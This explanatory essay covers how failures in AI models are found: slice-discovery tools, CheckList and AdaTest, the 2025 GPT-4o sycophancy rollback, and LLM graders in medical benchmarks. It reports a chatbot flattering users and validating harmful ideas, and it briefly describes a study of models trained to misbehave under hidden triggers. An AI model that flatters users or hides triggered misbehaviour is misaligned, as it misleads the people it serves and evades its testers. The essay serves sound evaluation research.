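The researchers tested Domino on 1,235 cases made from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In each case, a model did badly on a slice of the data that they had chosen. Domino found 36% of these slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier programs, and gave the slice's exact name in 35% of cases. The researchers built the slices from labels already in the data, so the test couldn't include a failure that nobody had a name for.

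### Do people draw the right conclusions?

A developer who acts on a wrong description of a model's errors may spend months collecting photographs of snow for a model that already performs well on them. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested how often people reach correct conclusions from the output of programs that look for such errors.

The 15 participants were computer-science students with some background in machine learning. The model detected objects such as giraffes, trains and broccoli in everyday photographs. Each participant saw 12 sets of 20 photographs and described the kind of photograph on which the model did badly, for example "broccoli on pizza". Each set came from Domino, from a similar program called PlaneSpot, or from a random sample of the model's errors, and participants didn't know which.

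The researchers then collected photographs that fitted each description and ran the model on them. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those photographs was at least 20 percentage points lower than its accuracy on the object in general. They found enough photographs to test 136 of the 180 descriptions.

| Source of the photographs | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
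| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |

Only Domino's lead over random errors was statistically significant. All three figures may be somewhat high, because the researchers estimated the model's general accuracy on the 100 photographs that best matched a phrase such as "a photo of a giraffe", and these were probably easier than average.

Participants' descriptions were no more likely to be correct when they fitted most of the photographs. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs from Domino or PlaneSpot fitted a description, it was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions based on these two programs. Suppose, for example, that a model misses 30% of stop signs whatever the weather, and 200 of the test photographs show stop signs in snow. The model will miss about 60 of these signs. A program that groups similar-looking errors may display 20 of them, and someone who sees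 20 missed signs in snow is likely to conclude that snow causes the errors.

Participants also disagreed about what the sets showed. Three participants described each set. For sets from the two slice-discovery programs, all three gave the same description only 25% of the time, and they gave three different descriptions 30% of the time.

Knowing more about giraffes would hardly have helped here. With X-rays, a radiologist would probably think of better explanations than a student, but could still see a false pattern in a selection of errors. Either could guard against this by testing the description on new examples before believing it.

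Few developers seem to use these programs. For *Faulty or Ready?* (2023), Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners about how they would check a computer vision model before release. The practitioners overlooked some kinds of failure and generally didn't use tools from research.

### A list of things to test

Testers can get a lot of help from a simple list of abilities a language model should have, such as handling negation, the order of events, or who did what to whom. In CheckList, the method described in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), testers write simple examples for each ability. For example, changing "after" to "before" in "Is it unhealthy to eat after 10pm?" makes it a different question. A version of BERT trained to detect duplicate questions on Quora treated such pairs as duplicates 98% of the time, although it had beaten human accuracy on the standard benchmark.

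In a user study, 18 people with experience in language processing each had two hours to find faults in this model. The researchers divided them into three groups of six.

| Help | Tests written | Abilities tested | Faults rated 3 or higher for severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| List of abilities | 10.2 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| List, templates and suggested words | 13.5 | 7.8 | 6.2 |

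The list alone more than doubled the number of faults people found. Adding templates let testers generate about 200 examples per test instead of five, but the number of faults rose only from 5.5 to 6.2, which could easily be chance with six people per group. Participants also rated the severity of the faults they found themselves. Still, the results suggest that ideas about where to look helped more than the extra examples.

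Many of those ideas come from linguistics. The participants didn't need to be linguists to use them, just as a developer can run PoseBusters without being a chemist. Someone with the relevant knowledge has to write the list, but the people who use it can find failures they would otherwise have missed.

CheckList helped even a team that knew its model well. Microsoft's sentiment-analysis group, whose product judges whether a text is positive or negative, already had its own tests for negation and emojis. In a five-hour session with CheckList, the group thought of about 30 tests, ran about 20 of them and found many new bugs. Some of its ideas, such as testing hashtags like "#IHateYou" and wishes like "I wish it was good", had not occurred to CheckList's designers.

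A later tool called AdaTest has a language model write more of the tests. A person picks out the ones that reveal real mistakes, and the language model then suggests others like them. Microsoft's *Partnering people with large language models to find and fix bugs* reports that experts found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList. People with no technical background found about ten times as many with AdaTest as with a more basic tool. The two groups' gains can't be compared directly because they were measured against different baselines. A count of failures per minute may also include many versions of the same fault.

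In *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023), people used an extended version of AdaTest to test OpenAI's GPT-3 and a commercial sentiment model, and found failures on 26 topics. The tool helped most with work that people do well, such as grouping failures and hypothesizing about their causes.

### False alarms from testing many slices

A good idea of where to look also reduces false alarms, because fewer slices of the data need testing. *Context-Aware Testing* (Rauba, Ruiz Luyten and colleagues, 2024) points out that searching a dataset for weak slices amounts to running a separate statistical test on each one. The more slices a program tests, the more of them will look bad by chance.

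At a 5% significance level, a test flags a slice if so large a gap in performance would occur less than 5% of the time when the model is really no worse there. If a program tests 1,000 slices of a model that has no weak slices at all, it will still flag about

1,000 × 0.05 = 50

of them. Now suppose that ten of the slices really are weak, and that each test has an 80% chance of detecting a weak slice. The program flags 8 of the ten weak slices and 0.05 × 990 = 49.5 of the others on average, so only about one flagged slice in seven is a real failure.

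The usual correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which gives 5%/1,000 = 0.005%. False alarms almost disappear, but the chance of detecting each weak slice falls from 80% to about 10%, because a gap must be much larger to pass the test.

Suppose someone who knows the subject picks only 20 slices to test, and six are among the ten weak ones.

| Slices tested | Significance level | Real failures flagged | False alarms |
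|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 5% | 8 | 49.5 |
| All 1,000 | 0.005% (corrected) | 1 | 0.05 |
| 20 chosen | 5% | 4.8 | 0.7 |
| 20 chosen | 0.25% (corrected) | 2.5 | 0.04 |

With the correction, the 20 chosen slices reveal more than twice as many real failures as the full search. Having just three weak slices among the 20 would be enough to beat the corrected full search, although choosing slices at random would include only 0.2 on average. But four of the ten weak slices aren't on the list, so this method will never find them.

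More data can also help separate real failures from false alarms, without an expert. If the developer retests the 57 or so flagged slices at the 5% level on a second test set of the same size, about 6.4 real failures and 2.5 false alarms remain, which is better than any row of the table. But both test sets need enough examples of every slice, and even one may not have enough for rare groups.

### Language models that guess where a model will fail

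Rauba and colleagues' own solution is to get the guesses from a language model. Their system, SMART, tests models that make predictions from tables of data, such as patient records. It works in four steps:

1. GPT-4 reads a description of the task and the data, including the column names, and lists groups on which the model may do badly, with a reason for each.
2. It turns each guess into a condition that a program can apply to the data.
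3. The program compares the model's accuracy on that group with its overall accuracy, and drops guesses that the data don't support.
4. SMART writes a report for people to read.

For one medical dataset, it produced these guesses:

| Group | Condition | Difference in accuracy | Supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elderly patients | aged 72 or over | 19 points | yes |
| Patients with several other illnesses | two or more | 3 points | no |
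| Patients under conservative management | recorded as such | 20 points | yes |

All three guesses sound reasonable, but one is wrong. The system needed the check against the data to perform well. On records of prostate cancer patients, the model's accuracy on the full system's top slice differed from its accuracy on the remaining data by 37 percentage points. The best of five programs that search the data without such guesses found a difference of 26 points. When the researchers left out the check, the system's difference fell to 17 points, smaller than those found by three of the five programs. They report only the size of these differences, not whether the model did better or worse on the slice.

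The researchers also simulated a dataset with five characteristics (gender, race, age, income and education) and damaged a model's predictions for some groups. SMART missed none of the affected groups when there was one, 5% when there were two and 38% when there were three. Sliceline, one of the search programs, missed 25%, 50% and 70% in the same cases. The test was easy for GPT-4 because people checking a model for unfairness would think of these characteristics first.

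SMART costs less than 50 cents for 100 guesses, and newer language models would probably guess better than GPT-4. But SMART can only check guesses against information in the data's columns. GPT-4 might well have guessed that treatment affects a model for collapsed lungs, but SMART couldn't have checked this because the X-ray data had no column for chest drains.

Relying on sensible guesses can also miss failures. Rauba and colleagues give patient ID as an example of a column that produces meaningless slices, and it usually does. But if a hospital numbers its patients in order of arrival, low IDs could identify the patients scanned before the hospital replaced a machine. A technician who works there might think of this, but a language model that sees only the column names probably wouldn't.

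Rauba and colleagues compared SMART only with other programs, so we don't know whether a doctor's list of 20 suspicions would be better than GPT-4's. They recommend that a specialist, such as a clinician, read SMART's report and judge which failures matter.

A more recent experiment suggests that hints are also important when the model under test is a language model. In *Who's the Evil Twin?* (2025), one team trained a model to behave badly in some situations, and another team had to tell it apart from a normal one. For image classifiers, one family of methods picked the bad model every time when given hints. For language models, the researchers found that effective methods needed some hint about the kind of input that triggers the bad behaviour. The team that planted the fault supplied the hints. Outside such an experiment, nobody has that information, so the hint has to come from knowledge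 of the subject, an earlier incident or a lucky guess.

### What "expert" means in these studies

These studies mostly use "expert" to mean someone who knows machine learning. AdaTest's experts and the people who tried CheckList had a background in machine learning and natural language processing. Johnson and colleagues recruited students who knew machine learning rather than the subject matter, because model developers are the usual users of such tools. In CATS4ML, the two experts who classified the causes of errors had experience with machine vision. The Mechanical Turk workers and AdaTest's non-technical users were attentive people without special expertise.

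None of these experiments compared specialists in a model's subject with laypeople on the same model. They show that laypeople can find confident errors in models for hate speech, photographs and everyday English, where almost anyone can recognise a wrong answer. They can't establish how much expertise matters in medicine or chemistry. Mechanical Turk workers, for example, would find few of the collapsed lungs that a model missed, even if they were paid for each one, because they don't have the training to recognise them.

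Ipeirotis later turned to specialists. In an interview with the NYU Center for Data Science, he described a system for detecting misconduct in financial institutions. The system's data already included past cases, so his team asked independent financial analysts to invent kinds of misconduct that nobody had caught yet.

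## The ChatGPT update that passed its tests and was withdrawn

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version had done well in automated tests and users in a trial had liked it, but some of OpenAI's testers had said it seemed wrong. Three days after the release, the company began withdrawing the update because the chatbot flattered people and agreed with them far too readily.

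Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, use the word when a model seeks human approval in unwanted ways. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, define it more narrowly as inappropriate agreement, where the model endorses a claim, preference or self-assessment that it should have corrected, qualified or resisted.

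### What OpenAI changed and tested

OpenAI explained the failure twice. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback, an explanation that Willison (2025) called "relatively thin". OpenAI then published a fuller explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

To update ChatGPT, OpenAI trains a model on examples of good replies and then uses reinforcement learning. The model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. The signals cover things like correctness, safety and whether users like the reply, and the developers decide how to weight them. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened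 the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The new version then went through four kinds of check:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated test sets | maths, coding, chat, personality | generally good |
| Safety tests | mostly harm by malicious users | among the best of the candidates |
| Trial with a small number of users | ratings, side-by-side choices, usage | users liked it |
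| Hands-on use by staff | how the model behaves in conversation | "felt" slightly off to some |

The user trial was an A/B test, in which a company gives different versions to different users and compares the results. In a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that OpenAI tested several candidates this way. Users preferred the replies of the one it called HH and were more likely to come back daily.

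Accounts of the staff's warning differ. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on tests, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team, which handles ChatGPT's tone, had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. A member of the team said HH felt off, and the Times describes it as too eager to prolong conversations and validate users. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review. The difference matters because developers can write a test for excessive validation, but they have little to test if they hear only that a model feels "slightly off".

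OpenAI went ahead with the update because of the users' response, a decision it later called wrong. It finished the release on Friday 25 April. Users soon complained of absurd flattery, and when one asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". OpenAI says the model also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. On Sunday night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

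That version, from late March, was also too sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, indicated as much when he complained about "the last couple of" updates. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept it because an older version would have been worse at maths, science and coding.

### How a reward for approval can favour flattery

Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan, and the model can give either a frank reply or a flattering one. The scores here are invented:

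| Reply | Main reward | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 |

If the main reward has a weight of 1 and approval has a weight of *w*, the flattering reply gets the higher total when

$$0.5 + 0.9w > 0.8 + 0.5w \quad\Rightarrow\quad w > 0.75$$

Raising *w* from 0.7 to 0.8 is enough to make training favour flattery. The A/B test wouldn't reveal the problem, because it also measures users' approval, and a model that has learned to please users should do well on it.

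Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how far such training can shift a model. In an idealised form of the training, the new probability of reply *y* to message *x* is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

where *π*₀ is the probability before training, *r* is the reward and *β* is how hard the training pushes towards high rewards. If every agreeing reply earns the same amount *Δ* more than every correcting one, training multiplies the odds of agreement by *e*^(*βΔ*). Take a model that agrees with a mistaken user 20% of the time, which is odds of 0.25. With *βΔ* = 1 the odds become 0.68 and the model agrees 40% of the time. With *βΔ* = 2 it agrees 65% of the time. The average reward also goes up, so the developers' own measure improves as the model gets worse.

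If the correcting replies score higher, the same training reduces agreement. To see which case is more common, Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several replies increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the others.

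Researchers disagree about how much people favour agreement. Sharma and colleagues found that matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which reply people preferred. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a weaker tendency in three datasets. In the dataset where it was strongest, people preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. In the dataset where it was weakest, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. The preference was often largest where agreement was appropriate.

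*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models at each stage of training and found them, on average, about as sycophantic before training on preferences as at the end. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) found that giving up an answer when the user objects was largely absent from models that had only learned to predict text, but present at every later stage.

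These studies concern how sycophancy first arises. GPT-4o had already been through all these stages, so in the April case only the increase from one version to the next needs explaining. A change in the weights could produce that increase even if people only slightly prefer agreement. OpenAI's explanation is therefore plausible, but OpenAI called it an early assessment and published no experiment that separated the effect of the new signal from that of the other changes.

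### What the testers knew

OpenAI describes its testers as experienced model designers who know its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave. They knew how ChatGPT normally talks, but they weren't specialists in a subject such as psychology or medicine. The case is therefore some evidence that people who use a model at length can notice a change that doesn't show up in its scores, but it is poor evidence that finding failures takes domain expertise.

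Recognising the fault didn't take much training either, since ordinary users complained within days. Users in the A/B test had liked the same model, perhaps because they were judging single replies. One compliment is pleasant, but a tester who is told that ten ideas in a row are brilliant will start to doubt the praise. This explanation would fit OpenAI's admission that it relied too much on short-term feedback.

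Model designers can notice that a reply is gushing, but psychiatrists are more likely to know which replies are dangerous for someone who is losing touch with reality. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, some of which began before the April update. In October 2025 psychiatrists at Stanford and the organisation Common Sense Media compared GPT-4o with its successor, GPT-5. They found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, but Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, said it couldn't detect harmful patterns that develop over a long conversation.

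### Was a test simply missing?

One could reply that the case has little to do with human judgement, because OpenAI had just left a sycophancy test out of its release process, even though its Model Spec discouraged the behaviour and its staff had discussed the risk. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022, and Sharma and colleagues had published theirs, SycophancyEval, in 2023. In one part of SycophancyEval, a model comments on a poem or an argument, first with no opinion from the user and then after the user has claimed to like it or to have written it. Another model judges whether the second comment is more positive, so a program can repeat the comparison thousands of times.

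The reply is largely right. Sycophancy was a known failure mode that OpenAI's release tests didn't cover, and nothing about it was beyond automated testing. But it is less clear that any one test would have stopped the update. Yang and colleagues scored the same models on three tests, and the results for Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, show how much depends on the choice:

| Test | What counts as sycophantic | After training on example replies | Final model |
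|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | dropping a correct answer when the user objects | 50.9% | 45.7% |
| Perez | siding with the user's stated opinion | 84.8% | 93.5% |
| ELEPHANT | validating the user, avoiding direct advice or accepting a doubtful premise | 74.5% | 74.0% |

A developer who had only the first test would have concluded that the later training had made the model less sycophantic. HH's worst behavior was praising and encouraging users, which a test of factual answers might not have caught.

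*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites work showing that measured sycophancy changes substantially when the user's view is phrased as a question instead of an assertion. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) identify five main ways of measuring sycophancy and criticize the research for not examining whether people perceive the replies as sycophantic.

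Memory of a user can also make a model agree inappropriately more often. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a paragraph about the user just before the user's message. Inappropriate agreement rose in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points and by 21 in GPT-4o Mini. The profiles were synthetic, so the increase for real users may differ. OpenAI's changes in April included memory, and a test that starts each conversation without it would miss this effect.

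### New release rules and newer scores

After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour problems, including personality, as grounds for blocking a launch. It committed to blocking a launch based on testers' impressions even when A/B results look good. It also planned to let some volunteers try new versions early.

GPT-5, released that August, was less validating. Some users found it cold, and by October Altman was promising a friendlier ChatGPT. The same month, Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by year-end. OpenAI still had a commercial reason to want users' approval, even though it now had a test for sycophancy.

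OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests of the model's alignment that could block its use even inside the company. OpenAI introduced these tests after a security incident, for a model with dangerous hacking abilities, so they don't show that the company kept its 2025 promises. Anthropic also tracks sycophancy between versions and reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6.

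To compare models across companies, Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote SycoDrift, a set of 3,298 messages designed to tempt a model into agreeing. Another language model graded the replies. When the 14 models were given no user profile, their rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. The average was 34% when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14% when the user seemed open to it. The newest models tested were GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer ones. Scores near zero show that developers can nearly eliminate the failure on a test like this. But the main score counts only wrongful agreement, so a model that objected to everything would also do very well.

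### How often are such warnings right?

The April story became public because the testers' warning came true. It doesn't tell a company how far to trust the next warning, which depends on how often testers also object to updates that turn out fine. Imagine two teams that each review 50 updates, five of them harmful:

| Team | Warnings about the 5 harmful updates | Warnings about the 45 others | Share of warnings that are right |
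|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 57% |
| B | 4 | 30 | 12% |

What happened in April could have happened with either team. A company that always acted on team B's warnings would hold back 30 good updates to stop four bad ones. As with Kaur's testing procedures, a warning is informative only if testers give it more often for bad models than for good ones.

Companies have little reason to publish a warning that proved wrong. Some correct warnings also go unreported, because if a company holds back an update, nobody finds out what it would have done to users. So published cases can make testers look better or worse than they are. Testers may have missed the problem in the March version, which was also too sycophantic when OpenAI released it, but the Times doesn't report what the Model Behavior team had thought of it.

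The testers' comment that the model felt slightly off is hard to judge in hindsight, because almost any later complaint about a chatbot's manner would seem to confirm it. OpenAI also doesn't say in its two accounts how many earlier updates had felt off to somebody. Developers could measure their testers' reliability by writing down each warning before launch with a specific prediction, such as "it will praise bad business plans", and then checking that prediction on a small group of volunteers. OpenAI's planned early trials could be used for this.

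## Language models as graders and testers in medicine, software and mathematics

Language models now contain much of what people have written about medicine, programming and mathematics, so the knowledge needed to find a failure may no longer have to come from a person. Developers already use models to do experts' work as graders, which judge whether another model's output is wrong, and as automated auditors, which also choose what to test. Programs such as SMART have shown that models can suggest sensible places to look for failures. It is less clear that they notice serious errors as well as specialists do, and most of the evidence comes from medicine.

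### Turning physicians' judgements into points

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025 to test how models reply in conversations about health. Such replies can't be graded against a single correct answer, so physicians wrote grading criteria for each conversation. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which describes a Chinese successor to HealthBench, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation.

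Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, explain how the criteria become a score. Each one has points, positive for something the reply should contain and negative for an error or a danger. The score for a conversation is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{points for all criteria the reply meets}}{\text{sum of the positive points}}$$

Here is an invented example for a user with chest pain:

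| Criterion | Points | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call an ambulance | +9 | yes |
| Asks how long the pain has lasted | +5 | no |
| Lists other warning signs | +6 | yes |
| Suggests driving to hospital | −8 | yes |

The reply scores (9 + 6 − 8) / (9 + 5 + 6) = 7/20 = 0.35. A model's overall score is the average over all conversations.

The model grader, GPT-4.1, checks the reply against one criterion at a time. Physicians have already chosen the criteria and how much each one counts, so the grader doesn't have to judge the reply as a whole.

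### Agreement with physicians

OpenAI compared the grader's verdicts with those of physicians who had graded the same replies. The result was a macro F1 of 0.709. F1 measures agreement on one verdict, such as "not met":

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Here *TP* is the number of times the grader and the physician both chose a given verdict, *FP* the number of times only the grader did, and *FN* the number of times only the physician did. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reports a macro F1 of 0.707 when the comparison was repeated on a sample of 3,000 graded replies.

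Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) note in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* that physicians agreed with each other no better than with the grader, with agreement ranging from 55% to 75% in both comparisons. Physicians split on 22.5% of the cases and were unanimous on the other 77.5%. Chance could account for much of that unanimity, because 77% of all verdicts were "met", and two physicians giving random verdicts at that rate would agree 0.77² + 0.23² = 65% of the time.

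Some of this disagreement comes from how the test conversations were written. The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high when a conversation lacked information or had ambiguous wording, but no higher when the medical question was uncertain. Better-written conversations might therefore reduce disagreement a little, although this factor explains only about 3% of the variation.

*EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) reports that on MedHELM, a collection of 121 medical tasks, agreement between a jury of models and clinicians was 0.47, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.43 among the clinicians themselves.

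HealthBench's comparison covered only 34 general criteria that apply to many conversations, not the thousands that physicians wrote for particular conversations. Hisada and colleagues tested graders on the specific criteria in Japanese, using 997 verdicts. Nine grader set-ups had F1 scores between 0.795 and 0.851, compared with 0.756 between individual physicians. The comparison somewhat favours the graders, because their scores measure agreement with verdicts that physicians had discussed and reconciled, while the physicians' score measures agreement between two unreconciled opinions.

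### How an average can hide a dangerous error

Suppose that physicians give 1,000 verdicts, 770 of them "met" and 230 "not met", and that ten of the 230 concern dangerous errors. Two graders each wrongly fail 150 of the 770 and wrongly pass 80 of the 220 ordinary failures. They differ only on the dangerous errors:

| | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous errors caught | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
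| Verdicts that match the physicians' | 77% | 76% |
| Macro F1 | 0.705 | 0.688 |

Both scores are close to the 0.709 that HealthBench's grader scored, so a hospital choosing between these two graders would have little reason to suspect the second.

*SycoEval-EM* (2026) tested whether models give in to simulated emergency patients. A panel of three model judges agreed almost perfectly with each of two clinicians on whether the model had given in (a kappa of 0.957 and 0.936, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). But the panel never recorded a rarer outcome, avoidance, because two of the judges always outvoted the third, which had found it in 7.4% of the conversations, about as often as the clinicians did.

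### Errors that no criterion mentions

Suppose the reply in the chest pain example also recommends ten times the safe dose of aspirin. None of the four criteria covers the dose, so even a perfect grader would give the reply 0.35.

In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They took a model's replies to 500 HealthBench questions and used a second model to insert one error at a time without changing the rest of the reply. The 13 kinds of error included wrong doses, missed drug interactions and advice to wait when the patient needed care. Twelve clinical reviewers, five of them doctors, checked a sample of 117 pairs of original and altered replies. In 80% of their reviews, they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

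The original and the faulty version most often got the same score. The AUC for telling them apart was 0.599, not far above the 0.5 that guessing gives. The original scored higher in most pairs for only three of the 13 kinds of error. All the reviewers agreed that dosage errors matter, but these were among the errors that affected the scores least.

The researchers think the main problem is that the criteria don't cover enough of the possible errors. A physician writing criteria can foresee that a reply might fail to send someone to hospital, but can't list every wrong number a model might produce. On HealthBench Professional, a later test with about two criteria per question instead of eleven, the scores distinguished the two versions barely better than chance.

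About a third of HealthBench Professional's examples come from physicians trying to find weaknesses in models, according to Becker's Physician Leadership's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*. GPT-5.4, in a version of ChatGPT for clinicians, scored 59.0, while replies by physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. The model's replies met more of the criteria, and it may well have been the better adviser, but a score that barely changes when errors are planted can't establish that its replies were safer.

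Farrow and colleagues tried two remedies. The first added a criterion for each known kind of error. This worked well for some kinds, catching 91% of invented evidence and 62% of wrong treatments, but the grader also flagged real studies as invented, especially those published after its training data ended. The second searched for evidence on each claim in a reply. On pairs that had tied, it flagged the planted error about 78% of the time, without anyone having to foresee the error. It also flagged claims in 55% of the original replies, and nobody checked how many of those claims were real mistakes.

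### Who has to write the criteria

Models can now do much of the physicians' writing. Hisada and colleagues adapted 79 HealthBench consultations for Japan because a plain translation would have kept foreign rules. In one case about chest pain, the translated criteria required replies to give Brazil's emergency numbers. A reply from Claude Opus 5.5 that correctly gave Japan's number, 119, scored 0.51 on the translated criteria and 0.84 on the adapted ones.

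GPT-5.5 drafted the changes using web searches, and a specialist then reviewed each case. The specialists kept the model's version of 81% of the criteria and rewrote 4% from scratch. Seeing the draft first may have made them more likely to accept it, as happens with machine transcripts. But two other physicians, who didn't know which text the model had written, then found nothing to correct in 94% of the criteria.

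The few foreign assumptions that survived until this review were hard to spot. In one case, the text named a Japanese institution instead of a foreign one, but only someone who knew the Japanese system would have noticed that the institution didn't offer the service in question.

Hisada and colleagues also say that deleting criteria and changing their points required human judgement. Their experiment can't show this, because they told the model not to change the points and gave it no option to delete criteria.

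The original HealthBench, written by physicians, also contained mistakes. They accounted for over a third of the problems that the Japanese team corrected during its quality checks. One criterion deducted 8 points for correct first-aid instructions, and the rubric for one consultation awarded 7 points and deducted 10 for advice to stop the same medicine. The ranking of 18 models hardly changed after the corrections, so a developer looking only at the ranking would not have found these mistakes.

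### When graders and specialists disagree

Szymanski and colleagues compared model judges with specialists in dietetics and mental health in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024). They chose these fields because an average user may not recognise bad advice or see why a dietary restriction matters, and they suspected that models would miss these things too. Later studies suggest that how well model judges perform depends a lot on how precisely a good answer has been defined.

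*Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* reports that physicians and a language model agreed on 93.1% of replies to surgical patients when both used the same four categories to classify them. The language model was neither more lenient nor stricter than the physicians overall.

Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, set a vaguer task. He cut off the second half of the user's last message in HealthBench conversations and asked whether the reply dealt properly with the missing information. On 50 replies, four model judges approved between 66% and 84%, while two independent clinicians approved 52% and 70%. The judges were more lenient than the stricter clinician, but the two clinicians differed as much as the judges did. Part of the disagreement came from the task, since 14 of the 33 shortened messages could still have been answered in full.

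A model judge can also be far too strict. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), physicians considered 8 of 120 replies unsafe. The model judge flagged all eight, along with about 45 others. It could still save physicians work, because they would read only about 53 replies instead of 120. But eight cases are too few to show that the judge rarely misses an unsafe reply, since a judge that missed 31% of them would still have about a 5% chance of catching all eight.

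The information available to the judge matters at least as much. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, tested judges on AI agents that look up patients' records and order tests or drugs. She planted one error, such as a tenfold dose or a skipped laboratory check, in each copy of a correct run, producing 416 faulty runs. Six models then judged the correct and faulty versions separately. The discrimination score below is how much more often they flagged the faulty version than the correct one, for errors that left the agent's final answer unchanged.

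| What the judge saw | Discrimination | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | −0.01 | 54% |
| Also the agent's actions | 0.46 | 39% |
| Also the data from the patient's record | 0.81 | 7% |

Judges that saw only the final answer were guessing, and they flagged over half of the correct runs. The benchmark's grader, a program that checks the agent's answers and orders, accepted all 38 runs in which the agent skipped a required laboratory check. A stricter program that Ghafouri wrote caught all 38 because it had a rule for skipped checks.

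Medical training didn't make a model a better judge. When given the full run, MedGemma, which Google tuned for medicine, missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, while the general model of the same size missed none.

Finding errors in ordinary medical text can be harder than finding planted ones. *MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj et al., 2026) used two model judges to check training data for a medical model. The judges found 3 of 6 factual errors and 1 of 4 hallucinations. A judge agreed only weakly with clinicians about which of two replies was safer (kappa 0.311), but clinicians agreed with each other no better (0.306).

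### Clinicians looking for unsafe advice

Clinicians can also test a model without a rubric by writing cases meant to expose dangerous advice. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* describes such a test of a health service OpenAI launched in January 2026. Clinicians wrote 60 cases, and the researchers presented each under 16 conditions, changing details such as whether a relative played down the symptoms.

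ChatGPT Health correctly sent patients with a stroke or a severe allergic reaction to emergency care, so a tester who knew only the best-known emergencies would have found nothing wrong. But it recommended too little urgency for 52% of emergencies overall. For example, it told patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to seek care within 24 to 48 hours.

The service also displays a crisis message when a user mentions suicide. The message appeared less often when the patient described a specific method than when they described none. Clinicians usually treat a specific plan as a sign of greater danger, so they would know to compare the two cases.

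Newer models still make some of these mistakes. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports a blinded test on questions about breathing problems. In 50 replies to high-risk cases, ChatGPT-5.5 recommended care that was not urgent enough 4 times, Gemini 3.5 Flash 8 times and Grok 4.1 11 times. The questions differed from those in the earlier test, so the results can't show whether triage has improved since January.

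### Do graders share the blind spots of the models they grade?

Language models learn from much the same text, so a common mistake in that text may mislead both a model and its grader, and the grader will then mark the wrong answer as right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found this pattern when one model judged the accuracy of others. Each judge overestimated models that were less accurate than itself, especially those from its own family. It also underestimated more accurate models, so a weak judge can hide both a model's errors and its improvements.

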